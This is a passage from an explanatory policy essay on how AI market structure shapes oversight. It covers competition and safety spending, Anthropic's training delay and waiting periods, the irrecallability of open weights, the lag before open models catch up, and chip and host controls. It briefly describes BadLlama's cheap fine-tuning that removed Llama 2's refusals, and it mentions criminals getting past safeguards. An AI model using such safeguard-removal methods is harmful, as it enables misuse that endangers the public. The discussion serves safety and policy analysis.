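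A firm that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Suppose two firms sell similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale of similarity, where 1 means identical) and each has a cost of 0.5 per unit. If one cuts its cost to 0.4, then under Tsoy's formula its profit rises by 78%, before subtracting the cost of the safety work, and its rival's falls by 25%. If each firm earned $100 before, the first gains $78 and the rival loses $25, so the industry gains $53. The first firm counts its own $78 gain but not its rival's loss when it decides how much to invest, which is why Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

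The developer at the top of the chain may spend too little on safety training, because the training benefits every firm that uses the model and the developer gets only part of that gain through bargaining. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum of safety raises investment, though a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. The results cover mistakes that become rarer with more training data, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. So competition may well produce polite, reliable chatbots, but that is little evidence about the disasters in *Racing to the Precipice*. A travel agency loses business when its chatbot gives bad advice, but customers cannot punish a developer in the same way after a catastrophe.

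Amodei believes competition can also spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and claims rivals then become interested in it. He admits the effect is strongest when the company setting the example is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

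### What a six-week delay buys

In November 2026 Anthropic tested how much a company can slow down alone, announcing a delay covered in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It put off pretraining its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from CEO Dario Amodei's essay that gives two main purposes for the delay, better protection for the model's weights and better alignment. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay, and that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of its lead.

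The six-week delay gave the rest of the world much less than six weeks of extra time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the delay's effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) reports that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working with the models they already have, so most of the progress continues.

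A waiting period slows that research directly. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to build the next one, and Anthropic will try 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Each day of waiting delays superintelligence by more than two days because the delays add up over successive models. Lifland estimated that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These estimates come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. All fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped slowing down could provide.

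Companies do pause training briefly despite competition. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, and that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. But in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies warn that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and ask the American government to support international work on tools for slowing everyone together. A shared rule would leave the leads between companies roughly unchanged, which removes the main disadvantage of delaying. It would have to cover Chinese developers to work fully, and Amodei estimated that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. Lifland concludes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably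 an international agreement.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a dangerous model. The developer could do this within a day for a closed model, but copies of an open-weight model would keep working on other people's machines.

The developer's safety training does not constrain those copies either, because others can remove it. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) spent less than $200 on further training that removed most of the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 and left its other abilities intact. Developers can make such tampering harder before release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to bioweapons out of a model's training data. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of training intended to restore the knowledge, although it could still use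 such information when a user supplied it. Filtering suits hazards that consist of specialised facts, but it is much harder to apply to hacking, because the same knowledge helps a model write secure software.

Most oversight therefore has to happen before release, while there is still one developer to deal with. After that, overseers can only prepare for the model's effects.

### The lag as time to prepare

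In 2025, AI policy researcher Helen Toner suggested treating the months between a new ability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". Based on the lag estimates for 2026, that buffer might last roughly four to seven months. Suppose a closed model goes on sale at the start of January with a hacking skill that no earlier model had. Testers need a month to confirm the skill, software companies need another month to search their products for the flaws it exposes, and writing and installing the fixes takes another three months.

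| Start of | What defenders are doing | With a lag of four months | With a lag of seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Testing the closed model | 4 months left | 7 months left |
| February | Searching for flaws | 3 months left | 6 months left |
| March | Writing and installing fixes | 2 months left | 5 months left |
| May | Two-thirds of the way through the fixes | An open-weight model matches the skill | 3 months left |
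| June | Finished | One month too late | 2 months left |
| August | Watching for new flaws | Three months after the match | An open-weight model matches the skill |

The same work finishes a month late under one estimate and two months early under the other, so the three-month difference decides whether the plan succeeds. A hospital that needs eight months to replace an old machine that nobody can update is exposed under either estimate.

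If the developer gives software companies the model two months before general release, defenders gain two months in both columns. Anthropic did something similar when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Theft of the weights would eliminate the lag, so a developer that protects its weights also protects everyone else's time to prepare. Even with the lag, January to May is not safe, because criminals may get past the closed model's safeguards or find the same flaws themselves.

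The average lag is also a poor predictor of the next one. Open-weight developers may need longer to match an unusually large jump, as AISI warned about the jumps of April 2026. Planners who need to be ready on time should use the short end of the range.

Legislators cannot act within either lag. The Commission took about ten months to designate ChatGPT after OpenAI published a qualifying user count, and two years to fine X. An overseer that lacks a power in January will probably not get it until after the open-weight model is released.

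### Hosts and chips

Most people cannot run the largest open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3 needs the memory of about 35 H100 chips, so nearly everyone uses it through a host. Governments could require hosts to identify their large customers, look for signs of misuse and stop serving a model that proves dangerous. Judging by the 29 hosts on AI Ping, the rule would have to cover dozens of companies, some of them abroad. It would miss anyone who rents bare chips and installs the model privately, unless it also covered chip rental companies. The rule would become less effective over time, because smaller models eventually gain the abilities of today's large ones.

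Chips are scarcer and easier to count. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026) describes an American rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

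Suppose Moonshot were the only developer of strong open-weight models, released one every six months, and always matched a closed model four months old. Its lag behind closed models would grow from four months on release day to ten months just before the next release, averaging seven. With a year between releases, the lag would grow from four months to sixteen, averaging ten. The longer interval would give defenders three more months on average, but no extra time against an ability that appears in the next release. Other developers would fill some of the gaps, so the gain is probably smaller, unless the rule slows them too.

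The chip rule does not affect models that are already public. It may also push Chinese developers towards Chinese chips, which Washington does not control. And it slows useful open-weight models as much as dangerous ones.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) looks beyond developers and chips to society's defences, which it divides into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or repair the damage. Against AI-written fraud, for example, a government could punish impersonation, a bank could delay large transfers to new accounts, and an insurer could compensate the victims. These defences work no matter who made the model the criminal uses, so they don't depend on market structure. But thousands of organisations have to pay for them, and many would be protecting other people more than themselves. A small company, for instance, pays to update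 its software, but its customers lose the most if it doesn't.

### What open weights do for oversight

Anyone can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission, and the developer can't withdraw it halfway through a study or redact its results. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside the model, which customers of a closed model never see.

Reliance on closed models is already making some research impossible to repeat. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2026. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that its developer had since retired or marked for retirement. About a third used one that no longer ran. For 1,348 papers, none of the closed models used were still available, so nobody could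 repeat those experiments through an official service. These are minimum figures, because many papers gave only a product name.

Downloaded weights last as long as someone keeps a copy, but Dong and colleagues point out that outsiders still cannot reproduce the models when developers hide the training data. Use of the largest open-weight models is also concentrated in the fewest institutions, presumably because few can afford the computers. Open weights didn't make researchers independent of big companies either, since two-thirds of the papers that used open-weight models used Meta's.

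Ordinary users also benefit. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, a company can keep a product running after its supplier closes or raises prices, and a country can keep using a model after a foreign government cuts off access. Hosts also compete on price, as the market-share figures showed. Users have this freedom because copies of the model are outside its developer's control, which is also why a regulator cannot recall it.

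*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes that critics assess an open model's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with search engines and closed models. If 100 criminals could carry out an attack with existing tools and 103 could after an open release, the release is responsible for three. The paper found too little evidence to measure marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. An American government review reached a similar conclusion in July 2024 and recommended monitoring over restrictions. Models have become far more capable since, so those conclusions are a weak guide to a 2026 release, but the comparison is still the right one. It also explains why the lag matters, because the first open-weight model with a new skill may add a lot of risk, while a model that only matches what criminals already have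 adds little.

### The structures compared

| Structure | Main handle | Reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few firms dominate | Safety duties and embedded evaluators at each developer | Nearly all use, through perhaps three to five companies | The companies supply the evidence and help to write the rules, and whoever controls them gains great power |
| Several close rivals | Rules that slow every developer at once, such as waiting periods | Every frontier developer in the countries that agree | A delay by one company buys days, and foreign rivals may not join |
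| Open-weight models become a commodity | Checks before release, then hosts, chips and defences in society | Large models that people have to rent, and the targets that society manages to protect | Nobody can recall the weights, and smaller models escape the hosts |
| Spending concentrates while weights spread | Duties on closed developers for new abilities, then the lag as time to prepare | 86% of spending but 44% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026 | Defenders may have only four months, and theft could leave them none |
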